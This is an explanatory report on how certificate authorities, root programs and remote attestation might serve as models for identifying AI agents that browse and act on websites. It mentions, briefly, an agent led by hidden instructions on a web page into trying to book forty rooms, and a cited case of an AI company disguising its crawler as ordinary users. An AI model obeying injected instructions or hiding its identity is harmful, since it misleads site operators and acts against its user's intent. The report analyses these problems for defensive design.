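# Certificate authorities and remote attestation as models for identifying AI agents on the web

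## What a trust anchor is and what a web agent has to prove

A web agent is AI software that visits websites and acts there, usually for a user. It might compare flights, fill in a form, post to a forum or pay for something. Its requests arrive over the same channel as those from a person's browser, and the site's operators often cannot tell who sent them or whether to answer.

Two existing systems help strangers on the internet trust each other. Certificate authorities (CAs) are organisations that vouch for the names of websites, so that a browser can tell a bank's real site from a copy at another address. Remote attestation is a signed report from a device's hardware about the software it is running, and the hardware's maker stands behind the report. Both systems depend on a short list of parties whose word everyone else accepts. Google, Cloudflare (which carries and filters traffic for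 a large part of the web) and others are now working on ways to identify agents, which again raises the question of who gets onto the list.

Suppose someone asks an AI travel agent for a double room in Lisbon on Friday night. The agent, which its company runs from the domain agent.example, sends a request to hotel.example, the booking site of a small hotel. (Internet standards reserve names ending in .example for illustrations.) The hotel wants the booking, but it wants to keep out programs that copy its prices every ten minutes, hold forty rooms without paying for any, or test stolen card numbers on its payment form. Any of these programs can start with the same page request as the travel agent.

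### Keys, signatures and certificates

A digital signature needs a pair of keys, which are large numbers generated together. The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the agent service, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Two procedures then do all the work:

- sign(private key, message) → signature
- verify(public key, message, signature) → yes or no

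Verification succeeds only if the signature was made with the matching private key and the message hasn't changed since. If agent.example signs a request for one double room and someone changes it to forty in transit, verification fails. In a sound scheme, forging a signature without the private key is computationally infeasible, even for someone who has the public key and thousands of earlier signatures.

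Passwords would be a poor substitute for public keys because an agent would have to share a secret with every website it visits. Meunier (2025), in *Web bot auth Glossary*, an expired draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards), considers this impractical beyond a few chosen partners. With public keys, the operator can give every site the same key, and a thief who steals a site's copy can't use it to impersonate the agent.

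A valid signature does not reveal who holds the private key. Anyone can generate a pair of keys and announce that they belong to agent.example. A certificate is meant to solve this problem. It is a statement that binds a public key to a name or other identity, signed by a third party that is supposed to have checked that the binding is true. The hotel can verify the third party's signature if it has the third party's public key and knows who owns that key. A second certificate could establish the owner, and a third could support the second, but eventually the hotel has to accept some key without further proof. That key, or its owner, is called a trust anchor, and the hotel's trust in other parties derives from it.

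The relying party is whoever acts on a credential. A trust anchor is mathematically like any other key, but the relying party, or more often the supplier of its software, has put it on a list of trusted keys. When a traveller opens hotel.example in a browser, the browser is the relying party and the list usually comes with the software. When the travel agent asks for a room, the hotel is the relying party, and somebody has to choose a list for it. Meunier leaves open who should issue the agents' credentials. It could be the AI company, the website, the intermediary server that filters the website's traffic, or some third party.

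### Crawlers, hosted agents and agents on the user's own device

A crawler fetches pages for its own operator, for example to build a search index or collect text for training an AI model, and no user is waiting for the answer. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that 52% of the crawler requests Cloudflare could sort by purpose in June 2026 were for AI training. Crawlers are the easy case for identification. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) points out that their operators tend to expect little privacy, and that reliable access can be worth giving up privacy for.

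A hosted agent runs on its operator's machines and serves many users at once. Examples include our hypothetical travel agent at agent.example and real products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Manus. If a honeymoon couple and a card thief both use the travel agent, the hotel sees their requests come from the same place under the same company's name. In *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a set of slides for an IETF meeting, Google asks for a way to separate each customer's traffic under a pseudonym, so that a few abusers do not cause problems for the other customers. Google added that it neither needed nor wanted the customers' real identities.

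An agent on the user's own device works in a browser on, for example, a home laptop. In July 2025 Google described most agents as virtual browsers in the cloud, and agents inside the user's browser as "coming soon". Such agents have since been released. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven agents, five of which ran locally, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. The idea of an operator fits these agents poorly. A company may have written the software, but the request to the hotel need not pass through the company's machines, and a private key shipped in every copy would not stay private for long. If the user built the agent from open-source parts, there may be no company.

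### Why User-Agent strings and IP addresses no longer identify anyone

Sites have long sorted visitors by User-Agent string and IP address. The User-Agent string is a line of text in each request that names the browser or program making it, and the IP address is the network address the request comes from. Neither has ever proved who a visitor is, and sites now have much more automated traffic to sort.

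Bots' share of web traffic depends on what one counts. Bots made 57.5% of the requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network in June 2026, according to *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Their share of all requests on the same network, including those for images and scripts, was 35.5% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier, according to *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (TechnologyChecker, 2026). Most of the difference is probably because a person's browser fetches many images and scripts for each page, while many bots fetch none. The security firm Imperva, counting separately, put bots at 53% in its *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026).

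Most of this traffic still comes from training crawlers rather than agents. Osmonbekov cites a count by another security firm, HUMAN Security, in which crawlers of this kind made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic. But the firm also found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown by 7,851% in a year, and Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) describes AI agents as the fastest-growing part of automated traffic.

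A client can put any text in its User-Agent string, so the string can't prove what the client is. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Cloudflare caught the AI search company Perplexity using the string to imitate ordinary users. Honest agents can have a reason to use a browser's string too. Meunier notes that an agent driving a Chromium browser may need to present itself as Chromium for pages to display properly, but the same string also has to identify the agent.

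IP addresses fail differently, because they are often rented or shared. A hosted agent often runs on machines rented from a cloud platform. The platform owns the IP address and publishes it as its own, the agent's operator publishes it too, and little ties either list to whoever is renting the machine. An operator can buy a block of addresses, but Meunier describes this as expensive and slow, and the block may have a bad reputation from a previous owner. An agent on a laptop uses its user's home IP address, which everyone else in the house shares.

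*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, suggests that few operators try to make their agents identifiable. Seven of the 30 published stable User-Agent strings and IP ranges that a site could use to check a visitor. Six used Chrome-like User-Agent strings and home or local IP addresses, as a human visitor would. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, though by April 2026 Cloudflare said that Google, Amazon's cloud business and Cloudflare itself were also signing requests from their platforms.

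For now, a site can identify agents well by watching how its visitors behave. Wang and colleagues had seven agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post to a forum on a website built for the purpose. Their classifier, a program that learned to sort visitors by typing, scrolling and mouse movement, distinguished the agents from the students and from one another almost perfectly. Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one of the seven agents. One clue was that ChatGPT Agent pasted text with Ctrl+V, the Windows shortcut, while its browser reported a Mac. In a similar experiment with six agents, Kang and colleagues reached 100% accuracy by combining behaviour with details of the network connection, although after three requests their classifier had only passed 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

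The makers of agents can change these habits, however. Claude normally filled in a text field in one step, but it typed key by key when the prompt asked for that. Even a perfect fingerprint identifies only a type of software. Two rival travel companies that build on the same open-source agent might well look alike, and the hotel would not know which of them to complain to. Sites can also use the same data to track human visitors, as Cloudflare concedes.

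### What the hotel may want to know

If agent.example could prove its name beyond doubt, the hotel would have the answer to one question out of at least five.

| Question | Evidence that bears on it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates this? | A signature that matches agent.example's public key | Which customer is behind the request |
| For whom does it act? | The user's login at the hotel | Whether the user wanted this booking |
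| What software is it? | An attestation report | Who is using the software, and for what |
| Is it authorised? | A record that the user approved one room under a set price | Whether the agent will keep to that |
| Will it behave well? | Past conduct, at best | The next request |

Engineers who work on login systems already draw some of these distinctions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) is a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. It treats authenticating the agent and authenticating the user as separate tasks, and the second includes capturing what the user meant to delegate. Authorisation, or deciding which actions to permit, comes after both. This is hard because a user who types "Book my travel for the upcoming conference" has approved only a general aim, and some system has to turn that into narrow permissions, such as a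 particular hotel, specific nights and a spending limit. An agent in a browser usually skips these steps. It clicks the same buttons as the user would, and South considers it nearly impossible to tell the two apart.

The question about software can be divided further. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish the model (the trained weights), the agent (a model plus its instructions and the tools it may use), and the workload (one running copy on one machine). The same model can be used in a careful travel-booking agent and a reckless one. A certificate for a workload can establish that the expected process is running without establishing what it will do next.

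One of these answers can be satisfactory when another is not. The signature from agent.example may be genuine while the customer is paying with a stolen card. Or the operator, the customer and the software may all be in order, but the agent has read a web page containing hidden instructions and now tries to book forty rooms. Conversely, a guest who has stayed at the hotel every summer for ten years may send a script she wrote herself, with no known operator and no attestation, and the hotel should welcome her booking. Otsuka and colleagues make the general point in terms of nondeterminism. The same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential for what an agent is cannot guarantee how it will behave.

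Identity is still useful here because a reputation can be attached to it. Google expects anti-abuse services to keep a record for each agent operator, so that bad users lower the operator's standing and the operator has a reason to remove them. This only works if a misbehaving operator cannot quickly and easily return under a new name.

A site may also not need a name. Meunier lists three things that a bot might prove: which organisation provides it, which user account it belongs to, or merely some attribute, such as having passed an earlier check. An anonymous credential does the last of these by proving that an accepted party vouches for the holder, without revealing which holder it is. This could be enough for a hotel that only wants to keep out floods of requests, at least until payment.

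### Three senses of "open"

People who argue about these systems tend to call them open or closed, but "open" can mean three things. A system is open to join if new parties can become trust anchors, open to use if anyone can obtain a credential, and open to inspect if outsiders can check what the anchors do.

The web PKI (public key infrastructure) is the system of CAs, browsers and rules behind secure web connections. It is fairly closed in the first sense, because a handful of browser and operating system makers decide which CAs to trust. It is open in the other two, because anyone who controls a domain name can get a certificate, often for free, and public logs list the certificates that CAs issue, so outsiders can look for wrong ones.

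Other combinations are possible. For example, hotel.example might buy its traffic filtering from a security company that keeps a list of approved agents. Any operator can apply at no charge, but the company alone decides whom to approve and never publishes its refusals. That list is mostly open to use but closed in both other respects. Alternatively, any hotel association could become an anchor, with each association vouching only for agents whose operators pay its membership fee. That system is open to join, but a student with a homemade travel agent still cannot get a credential.

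A system can also be open to join in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, anyone can generate a key and start signing credentials, but the key becomes an anchor only when relying parties accept it. In the strong sense, newcomers also have a way to gain that acceptance. Cloudflare wants this for credential issuers. It calls for an "open issuer ecosystem" in which websites choose which issuers to trust and can drop bad ones, new issuers have some way to earn a reputation, and no single gatekeeper controls who takes part. Its test for any new scheme is whether a person anywhere in the world could build their own device and browser, run any operating system, and still get access to the web.

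This is a demanding test, and Cloudflare has a commercial interest in it because it sells bot filtering. According to Weiss and colleagues, more than 20% of the web is behind its network. A small hotel in Lisbon will not assess credential issuers one by one. It will most likely accept its filtering company's default list. If most hotels use the same few companies, their freedom to choose other anchors will not help an agent that those companies leave out.

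## How a certificate authority checks a website and what its certificate asserts

Suppose that hotel.example has just opened and has no certificate. Browsers mark its pages as insecure, so the hotel's web developer applies for a certificate. The process can take less than a minute and cost nothing, and usually nobody at the CA is involved.

### From a key pair to a signed certificate

The hotel's server generates a key pair, keeps the private key and sends a CA a request to certify the public key for the name hotel.example. The CA has to check whether the applicant has any right to that name. In a procedure called domain validation, it picks a random value and asks the applicant to put it somewhere that only someone who controls the domain could. The applicant passes if the value appears there.

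The CA/Browser Forum (2026), a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers, lists in its Baseline Requirements where an applicant may put the random value. The applicant can add it to a record in the DNS, the directory that computers use to look up the address behind a name, or put it in a file in an agreed folder on the web server. The CA may not include the whole value in its request for the file, because a server that repeats requests back to the sender would then pass. The applicant can also use the DNS record to get a wildcard certificate, which covers every name directly under a domain, such as rooms.hotel.example and pay.hotel.example. The file is not enough for this, because control of one web server is poor evidence of control over all the others.

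CAs may also email an address such as admin@hotel.example and wait for a reply, but they must stop doing this by March 2028. *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* mentions past failures in which some CAs sent these emails to addresses belonging to a domain's ordinary users.

A program can handle the whole exchange. Barnes, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)*, proposed a protocol to replace the "ad hoc mechanisms" that CAs had been using, and the IETF made it a standard in 2019. For the hotel, ACME works like this:

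1. A program on the hotel's server opens an account with the CA, using a separate key pair for the account.
2. The program orders a certificate for hotel.example, and the CA replies with a random token.
3. The program puts up a file containing the token and a fingerprint of the account's public key.
4. The CA fetches the file and checks both.
5. The program sends the website's public key, and the CA returns a signed certificate.

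The fingerprint ties the hotel's file to one account, so another customer of the CA cannot claim the file as its own. When the certificate is about to expire, the program repeats the process automatically.

### Hijacked routes and checks from several places

Domain validation is somewhat circular. A certificate is meant to protect a site's visitors from anyone who intercepts their traffic, but the CA checks the site over the same network, usually before the site has a certificate to protect that check. Someone who can intercept the CA's request can therefore also answer it in the site's place.

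The networks that make up the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of IP addresses they can reach, and other networks often accept these announcements. When two announcements cover the same address, routers prefer the one for the smaller block. If the hotel's address belongs to a block of 512 and an attacker's network announces the half that contains it, traffic for the hotel goes to the attacker. The attacker then requests a certificate for hotel.example, receives the CA's request for the file and supplies it.

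In 2018 Birge-Lee and colleagues tried this attack on the real internet, against domains they had registered for the purpose. Each of the five leading CAs (Comodo, GlobalSign, GoDaddy, Let's Encrypt and Symantec) issued them a bogus certificate. The researchers also studied the domains behind 1.8 million certificates and found that 72% were vulnerable to an attacker anywhere on the internet who announced a more specific block of addresses. If the attacker instead announces the same block as the victim, only part of the internet will prefer the false route, but the average domain was still vulnerable to attack from 70% of networks.

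A CA that checks a website from several distant places can detect a false route that affects only part of the internet. The 2018 experiment was a major reason Let's Encrypt started checking this way, and the rules now require every CA to do so, under the name multi-perspective issuance corroboration. According to SwissSign, a CA, the rules require at least two remote locations, at least 500 kilometres apart, from September 2025, and the minimum number rises in steps to five by December 2026. A remote location counts in the applicant's favour only if it finds the same random value as the CA's main location.

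Checking from several locations does much less against a hijack that captures the victim's traffic everywhere, because every location sees the attacker's file. Such an attack is easier to notice, but several CAs signed certificates within seconds of the check, before anyone could react. Birge-Lee and colleagues therefore proposed a second defence, in which the CA distrusts routes that have only just appeared. An attacker would have to keep the false route up for hours, which would give network engineers time to find it.

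### How the browser verifies the chain

When a traveller opens hotel.example, the server usually sends two certificates. One binds hotel.example to the hotel's public key, and the CA has signed it with a working key. The other, an intermediate certificate, binds that working key to the CA, which has signed it with its root key. The browser already holds the root's public key, which is the trust anchor. In the notation of the previous section, it needs three answers:

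- verify(root public key, intermediate certificate, signature) → yes
- verify(intermediate public key, hotel certificate, signature) → yes
- verify(hotel public key, opening messages of this connection, signature) → yes

The check on the opening messages is needed because certificates are public. Anyone can download the hotel's certificate and present it, but only the holder of the private key can sign the opening messages of a new connection.

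The browser also checks the dates, that the name in the certificate matches the name in the address bar, and that the intermediate certificate allows its holder to sign other certificates. Without the last check, the hotel could use its own key to issue a certificate for a bank.

### What a domain-validated certificate claims

If everything passes, the traveller's browser has good evidence for one statement: when the CA checked, whoever asked for this certificate controlled hotel.example.

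The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* allows a CA to reuse a domain check for 200 days, and a new certificate can then last another 200. A browser may therefore accept a certificate that rests on a check made almost 400 days ago. If the hotel sold its domain in the meantime, the hotel could still hold a working certificate for that domain. By March 2029 the two limits will have fallen to 10 and 47 days, which cuts the maximum age of a check to about 57 days.

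The certificate does not show who runs the hotel, whether the building exists or whether a room will be waiting on Friday. A thief who registers hotel-lisbon.example can get a certificate for that name just as quickly. The traveller then sends their card number to the thief over a properly encrypted connection. The CA has made no mistake, because the thief does control the domain.

Many people read more into the padlock than this, or don't read the address at all. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web’s Identity Crisis*, showed 1,180 Americans a Google sign-in page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com, which belongs to the link-shortening service TinyURL. When asked to identify the website, 85% said Google and 13% got it right. Six address bars redesigned to draw attention to the real domain made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in. In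 another survey, British participants who felt comfortable most often gave the padlock or "https" as the reason. Browser makers have since made the padlock less prominent. In *Improved Security and Privacy Indicators in Firefox 70* (2019), Mozilla explained that Firefox's green padlock would turn grey, so that a secure connection would look normal and an insecure one would stand out.

### Extended validation and the other "Stripe, Inc"

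CAs also sell certificates that assert more. For an organisation-validated certificate, the CA checks the applicant's name and address, for example against government records or by visiting the address. For extended validation (EV), the CA makes further checks to tie the domain to a registered legal entity. These checks typically took days or weeks. Browsers used to show the company's name beside the web address of EV sites. The EV guidelines listed identifying the company as a main purpose of the certificates and helping against phishing as a secondary one, but the certificates did not guarantee that the company was honest.

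In December 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll published a demonstration that the company name in an EV certificate could mislead users. He had registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. The well-known payments company of that name is incorporated in Delaware, but each American state keeps its own register, as *Final part of phishing with EV* explains, so Kentucky could register the same name. Comodo then sold him an EV certificate. Bramus (2018), in *Extended Validation Is Broken*, quotes Carroll as saying that he spent $100 on the company, $77 on the certificate and less than an hour of his time. The certificate arrived about 48 hours after the company was formed. Safari showed "Stripe, Inc" in place of the web address, so a phisher would not even need a convincing domain, as Carroll noted in a passage quoted by Willison (2017) in *12th December 2017*.

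The CAs had no settled answer. DigiCert (2018), which sells EV certificates, conceded that the existing guidelines allowed Carroll to obtain his. Comodo revoked the certificate in March 2018, then decided this had been a mistake. Sectigo's *On Comodo CA’s Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* (2018) apologises to Carroll and says he had made no known attempt to deceive anyone with it. Meanwhile, GoDaddy had issued him another certificate for the same company and revoked that one too.

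Hardeman (2018) started an argument about the second certificate on Mozilla's security mailing list with the post *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky*. Wayne Thayer of Mozilla pointed to a rule that CAs must revoke certificates containing misleading information. Others replied that every word in Carroll's certificate was true. Eric Mill objected that CAs were now deciding which companies deserved their own names, and Ryan Sleevi added that disputes over domain names at least have a formal procedure. Hardeman wanted to repair EV rather than drop it, perhaps by publishing applications so that others could object before the CA issued a certificate. That might have worked for famous names, but someone would still have had to choose between two companies with an equal legal right to the same name.

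Even a unique name would have helped only if people looked at it. Thompson and colleagues at Google tested whether they did in Chrome for two weeks in January 2019. They hid the EV display from a random 1% of users and compared them with another 1% who could still see it, with millions of browsers in each group. To the first group, a genuine EV site looked just like a perfect copy without an EV certificate, so people who relied on the company name should have become more cautious.

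| Measure | Company name shown | Company name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Page visits that went to EV sites | 6.18% | 6.18% |
| Forms submitted, per EV page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved card details used when offered | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Site information panel opened, per EV page visit | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Of these four measures, only the last differed significantly. The large badge attracted clicks, some possibly accidental. But one of the 20 most visited EV sites received fewer visits per user when the name was not shown (14.3 versus 18.6), and the difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

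To study the Carroll problem, the same team surveyed 592 Americans, who saw a PayPal login page, and 650 Britons, who saw one for the bank HSBC. The company's country was given correctly, left out, or changed to Mexico, Russia or Brazil. Participants' comfort with logging in did not differ significantly between these versions. At most 8% of any group mentioned anything odd about the country, and one person who noticed Mexico still decided that "it seems legit".

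The field experiment can't rule out that a missing company name would help someone who was already suspicious, because every site in it was genuine and had the right address. Google also wanted the space in the address bar back. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, admits that no single study proves the display useless or beyond repair. Still, smaller laboratory studies from the 2000s had found similar results, and a change that millions of people barely reacted to doesn't seem like a useful warning. Mozilla thought one of the display's biggest weaknesses was that users had to notice when it was absent. Safari dropped the company name in 2018, and Chrome and Firefox moved it to a panel behind the padlock in autumn 2019.

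The European Union's *eIDAS* regulation provides for "qualified" website certificates that identify a site's owner, and detailed rules for them apply from 6 January 2027. Browsers have to recognise these certificates and display the owner's identity. EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that this repeats the mistake of EV. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit et al., 2025) found that some supporters of the EU rules had dismissed such criticism as disinformation.

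Only part of this history is discouraging for web agents. If the hotel's software required a company name in an agent's certificate, it would detect a missing one. It could also check the country or state of registration, which hardly anyone did in the PayPal survey. But it would still need to know which "Stripe, Inc" was the right one, and a correctly identified company can still run a badly behaved agent.

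### Why the weakest certificate authority matters to every site

The browser doesn't check whether the hotel chose this CA. It normally accepts any chain that ends in a root on its list, so any trusted CA can issue a certificate for any domain. Birge-Lee and colleagues cite a count of 135 organisations that acted as commercial CAs. Even if the hotel picks the most careful of them, an attacker can try the most careless. This also makes routing attacks easier, because a false route that reaches only a small part of the internet is enough if one trusted CA is in that part and doesn't also check from elsewhere.

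Suppose each of n CAs has an independent chance p of wrongly issuing a certificate for hotel.example in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a thousand and n is 135, this comes to about 12.6%. These numbers are only an illustration, and real failures are not independent. But the hotel gains little by choosing its own CA well, because even if that CA never failed, the other 134 would leave the risk at about 12.5%.

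A Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record helps more. It is a line in the hotel's DNS that lists the CAs allowed to issue certificates for hotel.example. Since September 2017, every CA has had to look for one before signing, and to refuse if the record lists only other CAs. Among CAs that follow the rule, this cuts n from 135 to one or two.

An attacker can still open an account at a CA that the record allows and try to pass the domain check with a hijacked route. From March 2027, CAs will have to obey two more specific settings, according to the CA/Browser Forum. The hotel will be able to name its own account at the CA and the validation methods it accepts, so an attacker's account can't get a certificate even if it passes the domain check.

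The attacker might also forge the CAA record, because the CA looks it up over the same network. DNSSEC, a system of signatures on DNS records, defends against this. Since March 2026 CAs have had to verify these signatures where a domain uses them, and may not treat a failed check as permission to issue a certificate. A hotel that hasn't set up DNSSEC has to rely on the CA's lookups from several locations.

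None of this stops a CA that ignores the rules or has lost control of its signing key. Browsers do not check CAA records, so they will accept that CA's certificate for hotel.example unless it is detected another way, such as through an entry in the public logs.

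## Who decides which certificate authorities browsers trust

The traveller who opens hotel.example has probably never heard of the CA that signed its certificate. Apple, Google, Microsoft or Mozilla chose to trust that CA on the traveller's behalf. Each runs a root program, the process by which a browser or operating system maker decides which CAs to include in its root store, the list of CAs its software trusts. Safari uses Apple's root store and Firefox uses Mozilla's. Chrome used the operating system's root store until Google began moving it to its own in 2022. Chrome on iPhones can't use Google's root store because Apple's policies prevent it, according to a copy of Google's documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

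### Getting onto the lists

If hotel associations started a CA just for hotels, it probably wouldn't be accepted onto browsers' lists of trusted CAs. Google's *Apply for Inclusion* (2025) excludes CAs that do not offer "a broad service to all browser users", and Mozilla's *CA/Application Process* advises applicants to consider working under a CA that is already on its list. Each new CA on a browser's list adds some risk for every website. Google asks whether a CA's value to Chrome users exceeds that risk, and Mozilla wants new applicants to make the same case in writing.

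If the associations decided to serve the whole web instead, they would start by generating a root key in front of an auditor. Mozilla's root store policy, last revised in July 2026, and Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) require the key to be at most five years old when the CA applies, and require audits at least once a year, with no gaps, from the day the CA creates the key. The auditor can follow either WebTrust, a set of criteria from the accounting profession, or the standards of ETSI, a European standards body.

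The CA hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Mozilla can reject an audit and demand another from a different firm. For audit periods that start in July 2027 or later, it will also require a detailed report on the auditor's tests and their results. Mozilla will keep these reports confidential, so outsiders will still have to rely on the public audit statements.

The associations would then file their documents in the Common CA Database (CCADB), which the root programs share. It holds each CA's audits, written practices and intermediate certificates. Mozilla wants every new intermediate certificate disclosed there within a week, and before anyone uses it to issue certificates. After checking the file, a root program opens a six-week discussion on a public mailing list, where anyone can question the applicant. The CCADB rules allow only three of these discussions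 at a time, and CAs replacing an old root go first. A good discussion does not guarantee admission. *Public Discussion of SSL.com CA Inclusion Request* (Clements, 2023) explains that each root program decides independently, using its own criteria and timeline.

Mozilla says a new CA typically needs up to two years to get into its root store. Mozilla's *CA/Root Inclusion Overview* gives an ideal time of four to eight months, but that assumes perfect paperwork and prompt replies. Wilson (2026), in *Mozilla News*, counted 30 requests in March 2026, of which 25 were in the first two stages and only one had reached public discussion. Google doesn't promise a timeline, and if it revises its policy while checking an application, the applicant has to review the new rules and resubmit. Apple (2026) adds roots in two releases a year and settles the contents of each about two months ahead.

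Microsoft is the biggest obstacle for new CAs because it was accepting none as of March 2026, according to its *New CA Application*. When it does accept them, it investigates their management and owners, including any state ownership, and has them sign a contract. Websites want certificates that work for all their visitors, so a CA that only three of the four programs accept will struggle to find customers.

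Neither Mozilla nor Microsoft charges applicants a fee, but both, like Google, reserve the right to refuse a CA without giving reasons. Mozilla is the most open of the three because it decides through a public process and hears appeals, though the appeals go to a committee of Firefox's own technical leaders.

A place on the list is not permanent. Google and Mozilla stop trusting a root key for websites about 15 years after its creation, with a transition schedule for the oldest keys. *Microsoft Face to Face 67 Presentation* (Goodley, 2026) proposed a ten-year limit for new roots. From September 2027, Google will generally allow each CA only two roots. The programs can also remove a CA for misconduct, and Mozilla's policy allows it to do so "at any time and for any reason".

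### How Let's Encrypt got in

Let's Encrypt avoided most of the wait by relying on another CA's trusted root. The Internet Security Research Group, a non-profit backed by Mozilla, EFF and others, announced the project in 2014. It wanted to issue free certificates automatically, but no browser had its root key. In October 2015 IdenTrust, an established CA, therefore cross-signed Let's Encrypt's intermediate certificates, meaning that it signed them with its own root key. A browser could then trace a Let's Encrypt certificate back to IdenTrust's root, which it already trusted.

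Let's Encrypt opened to the public that December. Mozilla accepted Let's Encrypt's own root in 2016, but the other major root programs did not all do so until the summer of 2018. Even then, many older Android phones never received the new root, so Let's Encrypt still depended on IdenTrust's old one to reach them. When that root was about to expire in 2021, Let's Encrypt had to arrange another cross-signature, which worked because Android did not check the expiry dates of its trust anchors.

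Let's Encrypt is now the largest CA by number of certificates issued, and by most counts it issued more than half of the certificates on public websites. A few others, including Google Trust Services, Sectigo, DigiCert, GoDaddy and Amazon, issue most of the rest. Let's Encrypt replaced many small purchases from commercial CAs and made the web PKI far easier for websites to use, because a small hotel, for example, no longer had to pay for a certificate or install it by hand. Becoming a CA that browsers trust did not get much easier.

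It would also be harder now for a new CA to start as Let's Encrypt did, with a cross-signature from a CA that browsers already trusted. A CA on Google's list must notify Google at least three weeks before it cross-signs a CA that isn't on the list, and needs Google's express approval. Apple has drafted a similar rule for CAs that outside organisations operate. There are good security reasons for these rules, because a cross-signature gives the new CA nearly all the power of the CA that signed it. But under them, a new CA that finds a sponsor still needs permission from the companies whose queues it was trying to avoid.

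### How the CA/Browser Forum votes

Most of the detailed rules for CAs come from the CA/Browser Forum, although its *Bylaws* describe a group with no corporate status and "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". Its voting members are either certificate issuers, meaning CAs, or certificate consumers, meaning the makers of browsers and other software that checks certificates. A company that is both has to pick one. Google, for example, runs a CA but votes as a browser maker.

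Anyone else can take part in the CA/Browser Forum as a non-voting "interested party" after signing a patent agreement. Henry Birge-Lee, whose routing attacks led to the rule about checking domains from several places, attended as a private individual in June 2026, according to the forum's minutes.

To change the rules, a member needs two other members to endorse a ballot. At least a week of discussion follows, then a week of voting. The ballot passes if it gets two-thirds of the votes from CAs and a majority of those from browser makers, provided enough members take part. Abstentions don't count towards either threshold. Once a ballot passes, members have at least 30 days to declare any patents that the new rule would infringe.

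CAs and browser makers can each block a ballot in the CA/Browser Forum, but the CAs' veto is much weaker because only the root programs enforce the Forum's rules. CAs obey those rules because Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla would otherwise stop trusting their certificates. If a ballot fails, a browser maker can still put the rule into its own root policy or program its browser to reject certificates that break it. Mozilla's policy explicitly overrides the Forum's requirements wherever the two conflict.

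CAs have no equivalent power over browser makers. A single CA could refuse to issue certificates that meet Safari's rules, but its customers would buy them elsewhere. Let's Encrypt, the largest CA, is a partial exception. If Google dropped it overnight, Chrome would show warnings on a large part of the web, and many people would conclude that Chrome was broken. Browser makers can therefore tighten the rules for every CA more easily than they can remove one that millions of sites use.

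### The long argument over certificate lifetimes

The dispute over how long a certificate should last shows how this works. Browser makers had pressed for shorter lifetimes for years. In February 2017 the CAs rejected one such proposal, CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017), by 24 votes to 1, with only Let's Encrypt in favour. The browser makers split evenly, with Google and Mozilla for it and Microsoft and the Chinese company Qihoo 360 against. A month later CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017) was a compromise that cut the maximum from 39 months to 825 days.

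Ryan Sleevi of Google tried again in 2019 with a limit of about a year. He mainly argued that mistakes lasted too long. Domain checks and certificates were each valid for up to 825 days, so a bad check might take four and a half years to disappear. All seven browser makers that voted supported the change, but CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) lists only 11 CAs in favour, with 20 against and two abstaining. The proposal failed because it needed 21 of the 31 CA votes cast for or against it.

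Apple then made the change without a vote. In early 2020 it announced at a Forum meeting in Bratislava that its devices would reject any new certificate that lasted more than 398 days, as *Apple Limits SSL/TLS Certificate Lifetimes to 398 Days* reports. The limit took effect on 1 September 2020. A CA could have kept selling two-year certificates for other browsers, but few websites would want one that failed on every iPhone. Google and Mozilla soon adopted the same limit.

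CAs had to work out what Apple's announcement meant for them. In *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, Santoni (2020), of the Italian company Aruba, understood that Apple would treat longer-lived certificates as a breach of its root policy as well as reject them. He pointed out that this did not follow from the published announcement and asked Apple to put it in writing.

By the time Clint Wilson of Apple proposed a limit of 47 days, the opposition had gone. The vote closed on 11 April 2025 with 25 CAs in favour, none against and five abstaining, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes. The new rules took effect that May and reduce the limit in stages:

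| Maximum lifetime | Applies from | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| 825 days | March 2018 | Forum ballot, 2017 |
| 398 days | September 2020 | Apple, after a failed ballot |
| 200 days | March 2026 | Forum ballot, 2025 |
| 100 days | March 2027 | Forum ballot, 2025 |
| 47 days | March 2029 | Forum ballot, 2025 |

Wilson argued, in part, that the longer a certificate lasts, the more likely it is that the domain has changed hands or someone else has obtained the key. A CA can revoke such a certificate, but revocation requires several parties to act in time, and they often don't. Browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably.

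The Taiwanese CA TWCA, which abstained, thought the final step from 100 days to 47 was too drastic. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes its worry that websites without automatic renewal might give up on encrypted connections, since browsers show a milder warning for an unencrypted site than for one with an expired certificate. In *Shorter certificates are coming*, however, the security researcher Scott Helme sees no reasonable prospect of sites going back to unencrypted connections. TWCA's point about the warnings seems fair, but a site owner who can't renew every 47 days can switch to a CA and a hosting company that do it automatically.

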